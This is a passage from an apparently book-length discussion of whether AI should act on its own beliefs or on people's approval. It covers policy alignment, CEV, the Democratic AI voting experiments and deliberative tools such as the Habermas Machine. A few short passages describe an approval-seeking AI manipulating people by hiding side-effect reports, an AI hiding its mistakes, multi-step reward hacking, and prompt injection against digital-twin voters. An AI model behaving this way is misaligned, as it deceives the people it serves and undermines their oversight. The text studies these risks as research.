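| The public's | 20% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 |
| The AI's | 1% | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = +8.9 |

The AI will launch the programme if it relies on its own estimate, but not if it relies on theirs.

### Whose predictions should count?

The researcher Abram Demski discusses this choice in a 2018 post called *Policy Alignment*. In value learning, an AI infers what people value and pursues it using its own beliefs about consequences. In policy alignment, the AI chooses the policy that people would want it to follow, judged by their beliefs as well as their values. If *U*(*s*) is the value people give to an outcome *s*, the two kinds of AI choose the policy π with the highest total, over all outcomes, of:

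- Value learning: (the AI's probability that π leads to *s*) × *U*(*s*)
- Policy alignment: (people's probability that π leads to *s*) × *U*(*s*)

Demski favours policy alignment. He imagines a plan much like the health programme, with no time to test who is right, and argues that an AI that goes ahead with the plan is doing something people strongly don't want.

A defender of value learning could reply that people also value being asked, so an AI that knew their values would take this into account. If launching the programme against people's will reduced its value to them by 10 points, the value learner's estimate would fall from 8.9 to −1.1, and it would not launch the programme either. But it would still impose a programme that it expected to be worth 30 points. Demski doubts that a value learner would always do what people approve of, though he says he isn't sure.

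### Can an AI tell beliefs from values?

Human error already makes it hard to infer values from behaviour. Demski points out that a similar problem would remain even if people were perfectly rational. Suppose the AI sees people refuse the health programme and tries to work out why:

| Possible explanation | Chance of harm | Value if safe | Value if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
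| People think harm is fairly likely | 20% | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| People think harm is unlikely but dread it | 1% | 8.1 | −2,000 | −12 |

The decision depends on each value multiplied by its probability. These products are about 8 and −20 in both rows, so both explanations predict the same refusal.

A bet would not settle the matter, because whether someone accepts it depends on how much they would value the money as well as how likely they think harm is. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 20% should be willing to risk £1 to win £4 if the programme proves harmful. Someone who puts it at 1% would accept the same bet if money mattered to them about 25 times as much after the harm had happened.

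Demski calls the general version of this Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. It changes a person's probabilities and values together while leaving all their preferences the same, so no choice they make can show which set of probabilities and values is correct.

A value learner keeps people's values but replaces their probabilities with its own, so it needs to know which explanation is correct. At the AI's probability estimate of 1%, the programme is worth 8.9 under the first explanation and −12 under the second. A policy-aligned AI can use the products of people's probabilities and values without separating the two, and it refuses the programme in both cases.

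In practice, the AI could ask people how likely they think harm is, and most answers would probably be informative. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, objects that beliefs and values are different, for instance because new information changes beliefs but not idealised values. That seems right, but watching people respond to new information would not solve the formal problem. The people in both rows would still make the same choices as each other after updating on the same evidence, so the AI needs more than their behaviour, as it does with human error.

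### The winning lottery ticket

Shah's main objection is that an AI that knows the winning lottery number should buy the ticket, even though its owner might disapprove because they don't know what the AI knows. It would be better for the AI to explain first, but Shah assumes for the example that it can't.

Demski replies that the answer depends on whether the owner thinks the AI is calibrated about lottery numbers, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. If the owner thinks the AI is calibrated, they will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and a policy-aligned AI will buy one. If they have good reason to think it is unreliable, they won't want it to act on its beliefs, however sure it is.

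The lottery needs very little trust. If a ticket costs £2 and the prize is £1 million, buying is worthwhile on average as long as the AI is right more than once in 500,000 times. The health programme needs much more. Suppose that whenever the AI and the public disagree in this way, one of their two estimates is correct. If the AI is right a fraction *t* of the time, launching is worth on average:

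8.9*t* − 12(1 − *t*)

This is positive if *t* is above about 57%. If the AI is right 80% of the time and people know it, they will want it to launch, and both kinds of AI will do the same thing.

What serves people's values differs from what they would approve when their trust in the AI doesn't match its reliability. Shah is right that if people distrust a reliable AI, deferring to their beliefs deprives them of something they would value. But if the AI overestimates its own reliability, Demski is right, and the value learner will launch programmes that hurt people.

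For small decisions with quick results, people can check the AI's record, so the risk of acting on its beliefs is fairly low. But no AI has a long record of decisions about new national health programmes. An AI that searches through many possible programmes will also tend to pick ones whose risks it has underestimated, just as the teaching programme with the best pilot score was probably lucky. Policy alignment therefore seems safer when a mistake would be large and hard to reverse. Shah also generally supports it because he doubts anyone could build an AI with fully correct values and beliefs.

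Another commenter objects that the whole point of a smarter AI is to achieve things people can't foresee. Demski answers that a policy-aligned AI can still search for plans nobody had thought of and use any forecasting method that people trust more than their own judgement. However, it has to predict what people would approve of, and it could get that wrong.

One commenter proposes a compromise in which the AI acts on its own beliefs but checks with people when its choice differs too much from what they would approve. This would work well for the health programme if there were time for a small trial. It doesn't help in Demski's original case, where the decision can't wait.

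### Judging actions after careful thought

People's approval would be a better guide if they first learned what the AI knows. Paul Christiano has proposed an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can use other AI systems to help them understand what the agent knows.

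Officials would study the data behind the 1% estimate for the health programme. If the data convinced them, the agent would launch the programme even though the public still put the chance of harm at 20%. An approval-directed agent can therefore act against people's present beliefs, but only when it expects that a human who had considered the evidence would agree.

The officials would only have to judge whether launching is a good decision given what the agent knows, without imagining the whole future of the health service. Christiano also expects errors to do less harm in this system. If the overseer barely considers the options, the agent will probably do mediocre work, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it energetically and hide its mistakes.

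But the agent acts well only when the overseer can recognise a good action. An overseer who can't see why a chess move is strong will give it a low rating.

The overseer's ratings also need to reflect how much better or worse each option is. Suppose officials give 1 to the best option and 0 to everything else, and the agent expects them to know whether the programme is safe by the time they rate it. The agent estimates a 99% chance that launching will get a 1, so it launches. It would do so even if harm were worth −10,000, which would make the programme's expected value about −90.

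### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, goes further and asks what people would want if they were wiser as well as better informed. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. If the AI's estimate is right, people want the health programme in the same sense that Fred wants box B.

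Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might count for less than a strong, clear one held by 10%.

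Yudkowsky also considers how far an extrapolated wish is from what a person wants now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. He thinks more distant wishes should count for less, particularly as reasons to do something. He wants the AI to be cautious about concluding that people would want an action, and to look carefully for signs that they would oppose it.

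One objection is that people's extrapolated wishes may not agree. Better information corrects factual mistakes, but people who agree on the facts can still have almost any goal. Even if everyone accepted the 1% estimate, some people might refuse the health programme on religious grounds. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should leave options open where people's wishes diverge, and call a programmer or shut down safely if it can't work out what people would want. This makes the proposal safer, but the AI may then offer little help with the disputes where a government most needs guidance.

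It is also unclear who could check the result. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a person who would approve or reject the outcome the AI predicts. But he points out that Americans from 1800 would have been horrified by parts of life in 2000. Even most people who opposed slavery then would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If the Last Judge is horrified, the extrapolation may have failed, or people may have improved in ways the judge can't yet appreciate.

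Yudkowsky does not solve this problem. His essay describes an aim without giving a workable method. He says he would not trust any design until he saw that it worked, and he leaves open whether it would need a Last Judge. He also says he might abandon the idea within a year.

### Overruling people for their own good

Acting on what people would want if they knew more can be paternalistic. Yudkowsky warns against this in ordinary life. He thinks we should accept a friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because humans are bad at working out what others would want and too keen to interfere. He makes an exception for parents and children.

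He thinks the rules are different for something as powerful as a genie. A genie that warns Fred about a dangerous wish and then grants it when he insists would not help him. But the reasons for caution between friends also seem to apply to an AI, at least until people have evidence that it is good at predicting what they would come to want.

Overruling a person because they have a fact wrong is easier to defend than overruling them because they have different goals. It is also often unnecessary. If Fred can look inside the boxes, nobody needs to choose for him. If the health programme is a vaccine, the government can publish the data and let each person decide. The conflict is harder to avoid if the programme adds something to the water supply, because then one decision applies to everyone.

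Deferring to the public can hurt people too. If most people wrongly fear a treatment for a rare disease and the government bans it, patients lose help they may want. A policy-aligned AI that followed the majority's beliefs would support the ban, so its builders would still have to decide whose approval counts.

### An AI can change what people approve

An AI that needs approval can also try to change people's minds. In the health example, people will approve the programme once they believe the chance of harm is below about 9%, the point at which the programme's expected value is zero. The AI could lower their estimate by publishing its data or by hiding reports of side effects, and if its goal is approval, it has no reason to prefer the honest method.

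Shah raises this problem in the discussion of *Policy Alignment*. He says that if the AI can explain a plan and people then approve it, the AI is aligned to "a thing that I can manipulate". One solution is to judge the AI's actions by what people believed before it said anything. People asked in advance whether the AI should hide side effects will say no.

But this can also block honest information. People who put the chance of harm at 20% may not want the AI to tell them it is 1%, because they think that is probably false. They would approve of the general rule "tell us what the data show", but they might also approve of "do whatever is right", which would let the AI act on its own beliefs again. Builders therefore have to choose how general the approved rules should be, and neither very specific nor very general rules work well.

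A more recent training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to remove part of the incentive to manipulate people and to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. A human judges whether each action seems generally good, and the AI learns to choose actions that get good judgements now. Filan (2025) discusses the method with David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

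Suppose an AI first makes side-effect reports harder to find and later asks for approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later approval would also reward the first step. With MONA, the reward for the first step depends only on how people judge it at the time, and they should judge it poorly if they understand what it does. MONA doesn't help if they don't understand. It may also prevent good plans whose early steps make sense only to the AI.

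People's preferences change even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that appealing to informed preferences handles only some of these changes. If people change their minds because they learn a fact, the AI can aim for what they would want once they knew it. But people also take up a new way of life, drift into new values or adapt to a bad situation. Their later preferences are not necessarily better informed than their earlier ones, so the AI needs some other reason to follow either set. It is also hard to say which influences on a person's values are legitimate.

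### Six things an AI could follow

The philosopher Iason Gabriel compares six possible targets for an AI, from literal instructions to moral values. They can give different answers about the health programme, even if the AI's 1% estimate is correct:

| What the AI follows | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Launch only if told to | It may take the words too literally, as with Midas |
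| Intentions | Do what officials meant by their instructions | Officials may intend something mistaken or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Not launch, if people usually avoid such programmes | Behaviour can reflect ignorance, addiction or low expectations |
| Informed preferences | Launch, if informed people would agree | Well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interests | Launch, because it is good for people's health | Serving interests can violate rights, and different people's interests conflict |
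| Values | Launch, if society's moral principles allow it without consent | People disagree about moral principles |

Value learning, as Demski describes it, is closest to following informed preferences, with the AI deciding which information is correct. Policy alignment doesn't exactly match any row, because it uses people's current beliefs but can apply them to policies nobody has considered.

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that combine the other targets. A principle might tell the AI to follow a person's wishes unless this would harm somebody else. He thinks builders should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than seek the one true moral theory and impose it, since reasonable people would still disagree. Human rights are one possible source of such principles.

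### Standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences are the wrong target, but they think one set of principles for all AI is too broad. They propose that each AI should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

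They argue that developers already do something like this, although developers call it learning preferences. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether each answer is helpful or harmless, which can differ from whether they would enjoy it. For example, most users might like a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and if developers simply added up those preferences, the chatbot would write such stories. Under an agreed standard, copyright holders could have a veto.

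A good assistant, in their account, stays uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't assume that a choice in one situation applies to another. When somebody faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets a person's values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it refuses to help people hurt others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give practical reasons for rejecting a single AI that maximises everyone's preferences. Finding the best plan for a whole society would take far too much computation, and companies and governments have little incentive to build an impartial planner. Such an AI would concentrate enormous power and might serve the values of its creators. They present these arguments as a research agenda, not decisive proof.

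A standard for health policy could require the AI to publish its estimate and data, an independent regulator to check both, and elected officials to decide. This would avoid having to choose in advance between the AI's 1% and the public's 20%. Some people who still feared the programme might accept it because they trusted the procedure.

This seems more suitable for public policy than having the AI alone decide what people's values require. But someone still has to decide who takes part in the negotiations, and powerful groups may get the standards they want. A written standard can also go wrong in the same ways as any other specified goal, as with the rule that led the judges to fail answers explaining CPR. And people who agree to a standard in advance may still reject its results, as happened with Ofqual's grades.

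## Can an AI design policies by aiming for people's votes?

People may reject the results of a standard they agreed to in advance, so it might be better to let them try the results first and then vote. An AI could use their votes as its specified goal. Unlike in the AI Economist, nobody would then have to choose a social welfare function.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on a small scale in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They trained an AI to share out money in a game, then held elections between its rule and several others.

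### The investment game

Four people play for ten rounds. In each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players decide how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A referee then divides the fund among them.

The researchers started with three rules for dividing the shared pot. The strict egalitarian rule gives every player the same amount. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their own coins they put in, so a player who puts in 4 of 4 coins gets twice as much as one who puts in 5 of 10.

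Suppose the richest player gets 10 coins and the others get 4. The players put in 13 coins between them, and the fund grows to 20.8:

| Player | Puts in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 5 of 10 | 5.2 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Two poorer players, each | 4 of 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Third poorer player | 0 of 4 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, and contributions fell as people learned to rely on what others put in. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but leaves the richest player far ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to contribute more but the richest player did not, which kept the fund small.

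### Training on imitation players

An AI that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people could play. Koster and colleagues therefore built virtual players by training neural networks on about 4,000 records of earlier play to predict how much a person would contribute next.

The virtual players also voted. In pilot games, the best predictor of someone's vote was how much they received from the fund relative to the coins they started with. If *a* and *b* are a player's totals of payout divided by starting coins under rules A and B, the virtual player votes for A with probability:

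1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(*a* − *b*)))

A lead of 1 gives A an 80% chance of the vote. One extra coin in each of the ten rounds adds 1 to the total of a player who starts with 10 coins, but 2.5 to the total of a player who starts with 4. The votes of the three poorer players therefore take fewer coins to win.

The AI played about 5 million simulated games to learn how to win as many virtual votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. That rule was the strongest of the hand-made rules in a simulated tournament.

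The rule the AI found also pays people mainly according to what share of their coins they put in, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. The researchers had given the AI no memory of earlier rounds, partly to keep its rule simple enough to explain.

### Elections among real players

New groups of four people then played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play again. Each rule's chance of being used for the last four rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so the vote affected the players' earnings and nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

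| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who earned £2 for every vote they won. They had practised on virtual players for up to an hour, far less than the AI had. They rewarded poorer players less than the AI did for contributing most of what they had. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), reports the result against them as 63.3%.

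The AI's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the two most unequal kinds of game, where it got 47.4% of the votes. Koster and colleagues describe this as no reliable difference. The earlier version gives the result for each kind of game, along with what the virtual players had predicted:

| Coins for the richest player and the others | Predicted share for the AI's rule | Actual share |
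|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

In the most unequal games, the AI's rule lost by 13 percentage points. The published test checked only whether the AI's rule was more popular, so it could not show that the rule was less popular. The virtual players predicted the right winner in four of the five cases, but they barely predicted where the rule would do well or badly.

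### A wrong model of people

If people try to earn as much as they can, an AI might not need to learn from their behaviour. To test this, Koster and colleagues trained another AI on "rational" players instead of imitations of people.

Each rational player knew exactly how the referee's rule worked. After every round, it adjusted its contribution in the direction that would have raised its earnings if the others' contributions had stayed the same. It voted by the same formula as the imitation players. Both AIs therefore had the same goal and the same model of voting, and differed only in their models of how people respond to what they are paid.

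When players started with unequal amounts, the AI trained on rational players paid mostly the three poorer ones. With human players, the richest soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players lost out too, even though the rule had seemed likely to win a vote by three to one. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on human behaviour.

Some invented numbers show how the poorer players can lose. Suppose the richest player puts in 8 of 10 coins and the others each put in 3 of 4, so the fund grows from 17 to 27.2. The poorer players share whatever the richest doesn't get:

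| What happens | Each poorer player's earnings over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| The richest gets 8.5 coins a round and keeps contributing | 72 |
| The richest gets nothing but keeps contributing | 101 |
| The richest gets nothing and stops after the first round | 62 |

An AI that expects the richest player to keep contributing will pay that player nothing, because 101 is better than 72. If the richest player then stops contributing, the others end up with 62.

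The rational players may have been misleading for at least two reasons. Real people had to work out the rule from experience, while the rational players already knew it. People may also stop contributing when they feel cheated, even if another coin would earn them a little more. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

This AI aimed for votes and lost them because it predicted people's behaviour wrongly, not because its goal left anything out. This supports policy alignment, since an AI that acts on its own beliefs about consequences can be confident in a plan that real people would soon reject.

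More than two in five people preferred the rule trained on rational players, so the result is not overwhelming. In the unequal games, support for the human-trained rule ranged from 51.4% to 66.7%. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules performed almost identically and the human-trained rule got 47.9% of the vote, so training on rational players may have been good enough there.

A different model of self-interested players might also do better. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another AI, trained on simulated players that learned as they played. Its rule did encourage real people to contribute. So simulated players can be useful, but builders can't tell from the simulation alone whether real people will behave the same way.

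### What the votes leave out

The participants played for up to £8 in a game that took less than half an hour. People might judge a change in tax or pension rules differently, because it can affect their income for decades. After voting, players answered questions about the two referees. The best predictor of their vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off, although their views on fairness mattered too.

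An AI that aims for votes has a reason to favour a majority over a minority. In this game, the richest player had some protection because they could stop contributing, and in the most unequal games they held 10 of the 16 coins. People who depend on a disability benefit have nothing similar to withhold, so an AI could win votes by cutting their benefit and sharing the money among everyone else. As in the Pell Grant example, a vote does not show how much a person has at stake.

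Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's goal, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. This could help, but somebody would have to specify the protections, which brings back part of the problem that voting was meant to avoid. They also say they are not proposing government by AI, and that elected people should decide whether to adopt a policy.

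The players at least voted on results they had experienced, unlike the respondents to Ofqual's consultation. But ten rounds may be too few to reveal slow harms, such as those from a policy that pays people well now but leaves too little for later.

Players also did not know which referee was an AI. If they had known, its rule might have won fewer votes, since participants in the UK benefits experiment slightly preferred public servants.

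### Higher earnings but lower ratings

The researchers later studied a game in which people can use up a shared resource (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*). Each group of four starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager hands out units from the pool, and players decide how much to keep and how much to give back. Whatever they give back grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 units or recover once it is empty.

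This time the AI aimed to maximize the total amount players kept over 40 rounds, not their votes. It learned to share more equally when the pool was large. If a player gave nothing back, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to draw them back in. Groups earned more under the AI than under rules that shared the pool equally or in proportion to what each player had last given back.

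The AI's policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule based on it. If the pool contains *R* units, the manager shares a fraction (*R*/200)²² of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last gave back. With 200 units, everyone gets the same amount. With 190, the manager shares about a third of the pool equally, and with 180, about a tenth.

Koster and colleagues then compared the simple rule with a retrained version of the AI, using 80 groups for each. Groups playing under the AI earned more, but the simple rule divided earnings more equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more eager to play with it again.

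So the AI did better on its specified goal, but people liked its policy less. The reason is unclear because the researchers told players how the simple rule worked but told the AI's players only its goal. Players may have preferred the explanation, the greater equality or both. Each group played under only one of the two managers, so nobody chose between them directly.

In another experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI but fell under the proportional rule. A short trial can therefore fail to show a policy's benefits as well as its harms, though this experiment compared earnings rather than votes.

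### Can simulated voters replace real ones?

An AI designing a new policy has to predict how people will respond to it, but the available data comes from people living under older policies. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method, HCMD-zero, that gathers new data as the rule changes. People first play the investment game under a random rule and vote, and an AI trains on models that imitate them to find a more popular rule. New people then try that rule, and the process repeats. After about seven rounds, the AI's rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

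A government can't try seven pension reforms in a row to collect votes on each. If people knew their votes were training an AI, they could also vote strategically to influence the final policy.

Language models might provide a faster test, since they have been trained on a lot of text about what people in different places want. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) simulated referendums on public transport in Chicago and Houston. The 27 proposals covered every combination of a low, medium or high bus fare, sales tax and fee for drivers. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a representative of each community and voted for what would serve that community best.

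The top proposals stayed much the same under different voting methods, including one in which representatives ranked up to five proposals and one in which they approved as many as they liked. GPT-4o voted more consistently and decisively than Claude, and its reasons were always positive in tone. Claude's votes were more nuanced and its reasons more varied in tone, but the two models' average preferences were similar.

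Yan and colleagues compared the winning proposals with those that a standard travel model ranked best for all travellers together or for the worst-off traveller. The two sets broadly agreed, except that the simulated voters disliked taxes more. However, the language models had received the travel model's forecasts before voting, so some agreement was likely. The travel model also describes a simplified square city with evenly spread residents.

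A travel model can't show whether real residents would vote the same way. The simulated voters' dislike of taxes might reflect something about the public that the travel model leaves out, or a bias in the language models. GPT-4o also chose lower taxes and higher driver fees in Houston than in Chicago. Yan and colleagues take this as a hint that its choices reflect local politics. The lower taxes fit that explanation, but higher driver fees seem odd for a city where most people drive. Comparing the simulated votes with a poll in each city would help show whether they match residents' preferences.

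### Digital representatives

Some researchers want to give each citizen an AI representative, or digital twin, that learns their views and votes on their behalf. Citizens now usually choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, and few have time to study every proposal. A digital twin could support one party's health policy and another's tax policy if its owner preferred them.

In his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this idea using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, during which volunteers compared pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals by Lula and Bolsonaro. He trained six language models on some of these choices and checked how well they predicted other choices.

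The models predicted individual choices better than a rule that assumed left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people always prefer Bolsonaro's. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a closer estimate of all participants' overall preferences than the sample alone.

This is better evidence than agreement with a travel model, because real people had made the choices. But a party-line rule is fairly easy to beat, and the participants were volunteers, so the models may do worse for Brazilians in general. A method that improves an opinion poll may also be too inaccurate to cast people's votes.

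Even accurate digital twins can reverse a result if they make more mistakes about one side than the other. Suppose 550 out of 1,000 citizens support a policy, and the twins correctly predict the votes of 80% of supporters and 95% of opponents. They are correct for nearly 87% of people overall, but they cast only about 463 votes in favour, so the policy loses. If they were wrong for 15% of each side, they would cast 535 votes in favour and the policy would pass.

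A twin trained on past choices also can't predict that a new argument would change its owner's mind. And an AI that designs policies to win the twins' votes has a reason to find proposals on which the twins predict their owners' votes wrongly, as with any other proxy.

People could also try to manipulate the system. Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks in which a contribution to a debate acts as an instruction to the language model, for example to amplify one opinion or suppress another. How well the attacks worked depended on the balance of opinions and the style of argument.

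## Can deliberation tell an AI what people want?

A government can ask people to deliberate, so that they hear the arguments before they answer, instead of predicting their votes from their past choices. It could then build their answer into an AI's goal or use it to work out which policies belong in *A*, the set people find acceptable.

In the early 2000s, Americans objected to the formula that decided who received a donated kidney. It counted time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained, and critics asked whether it was fair to older patients and those in most urgent need. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how many rounds of public consultation led to a new formula with ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the formula, but the process took 20 years.

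### What deliberation adds to a poll

A poll could have asked whether younger patients should come first, but polls usually cover only a few judgements, and the answers can depend on the wording. Deliberation can add information, because members of a citizens' assembly usually hear from experts before they decide. It also lets people give reasons. A patient on dialysis can explain what another year of waiting is like, which may change how others weigh it. And people may find a compromise that no poll offered, such as giving the kidneys likely to last longest to the patients likely to live longest.

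People who deliberate can also change the question they are asked. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* argues that participants should be able to challenge how researchers frame a problem, not just give opinions within that frame.

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between equality, participation and deliberation. A referendum counts everyone equally and lets everyone take part, but people may vote without much thought. An open online forum has plenty of discussion, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives its members equal time and good information, but hardly anyone gets a seat. Some hope AI can bring assembly-quality deliberation to many more people.

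OpenAI uses the term "deliberative alignment" for training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Members of the public do not take part.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like this:

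1. Each person in a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements of what the group has in common.
3. A reward model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several winners, and the participants rank those themselves.
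5. Each person privately writes a critique of the group's top statement.
6. The machine uses the critiques to write and select new statements, and the participants rank these too.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The participants never talk to each other, only to the machine.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, if there is one. In the earlier example where 60% of people rank three policies X > Y > Z and 40% rank them Y > Z > X, it would pick X, which 40% rank last. So the rule itself does little to protect a minority. The protection has to come from the critiques and from the language model, which can write a statement that both sides prefer to X.

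An earlier version combined people's predicted scores with a social welfare function, either utilitarian or Rawlsian. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that this requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and that people might gain by exaggerating. Rankings avoid that, but they don't show how much anyone has at stake.

### Did it help people agree?

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups each compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a participant who had received some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead, and a professional mediator might do better. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

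The critiques seem to have been useful. Participants in three further groups preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which some of the revised statements did not use the critiques. People gave higher rankings to the statements that did.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the majority side of an issue minus the percentage on the other side. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points after deliberation, roughly as if one person had switched to the majority side in one in five groups. In the first set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

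Agreement did not change when people read each other's opinions without a mediator, but it also seemed to rise in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The benefit may therefore come from good mediation, with AI making it faster and cheaper.

Minority views had some influence on the statements. In groups that disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Judging by the position of the text, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

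The researchers then recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK population for an online citizens' assembly with three weekly sessions of an hour. Opinion shifted on five of its nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
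| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three. Views on Brexit did not change. On asylum, an AI following the first poll would have chosen the opposite policy from one following the second, so the timing of a government's poll can matter a lot.

There is less evidence that the second answer was better informed. The assembly left out the expert testimony that usually comes first, and the machine does not check facts, so its statement may repeat a false belief that everyone in a group shares. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine.

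### Writing a chatbot's rules with the public

A statement about asylum policy does not yet give an AI rules to follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues went further and trained a language model on rules from the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, collaborated on the project.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything irrelevant or offensive, which left 275 statements.

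Polis sorts people with similar voting records into opinion groups, and here it found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. They kept statements that scored above about 0.72. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300:

| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score | Kept? |
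|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 60% | 88% | 0.60 | No |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

The first statement is more popular overall but scores lower because many people in the smaller group don't agree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring addresses this objection only for minorities large enough to form their own group. A rule that would hurt the 5% of people in each group who have a certain disability still scores 0.90 if everyone else likes it.

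The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They chose the cut-off so that the public's rules would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the ideas appeared in both. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and they more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

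Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well at maths, language tasks and helpfulness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters' comparisons of harmlessness put the models 22 points apart, which means one would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model was more harmless.

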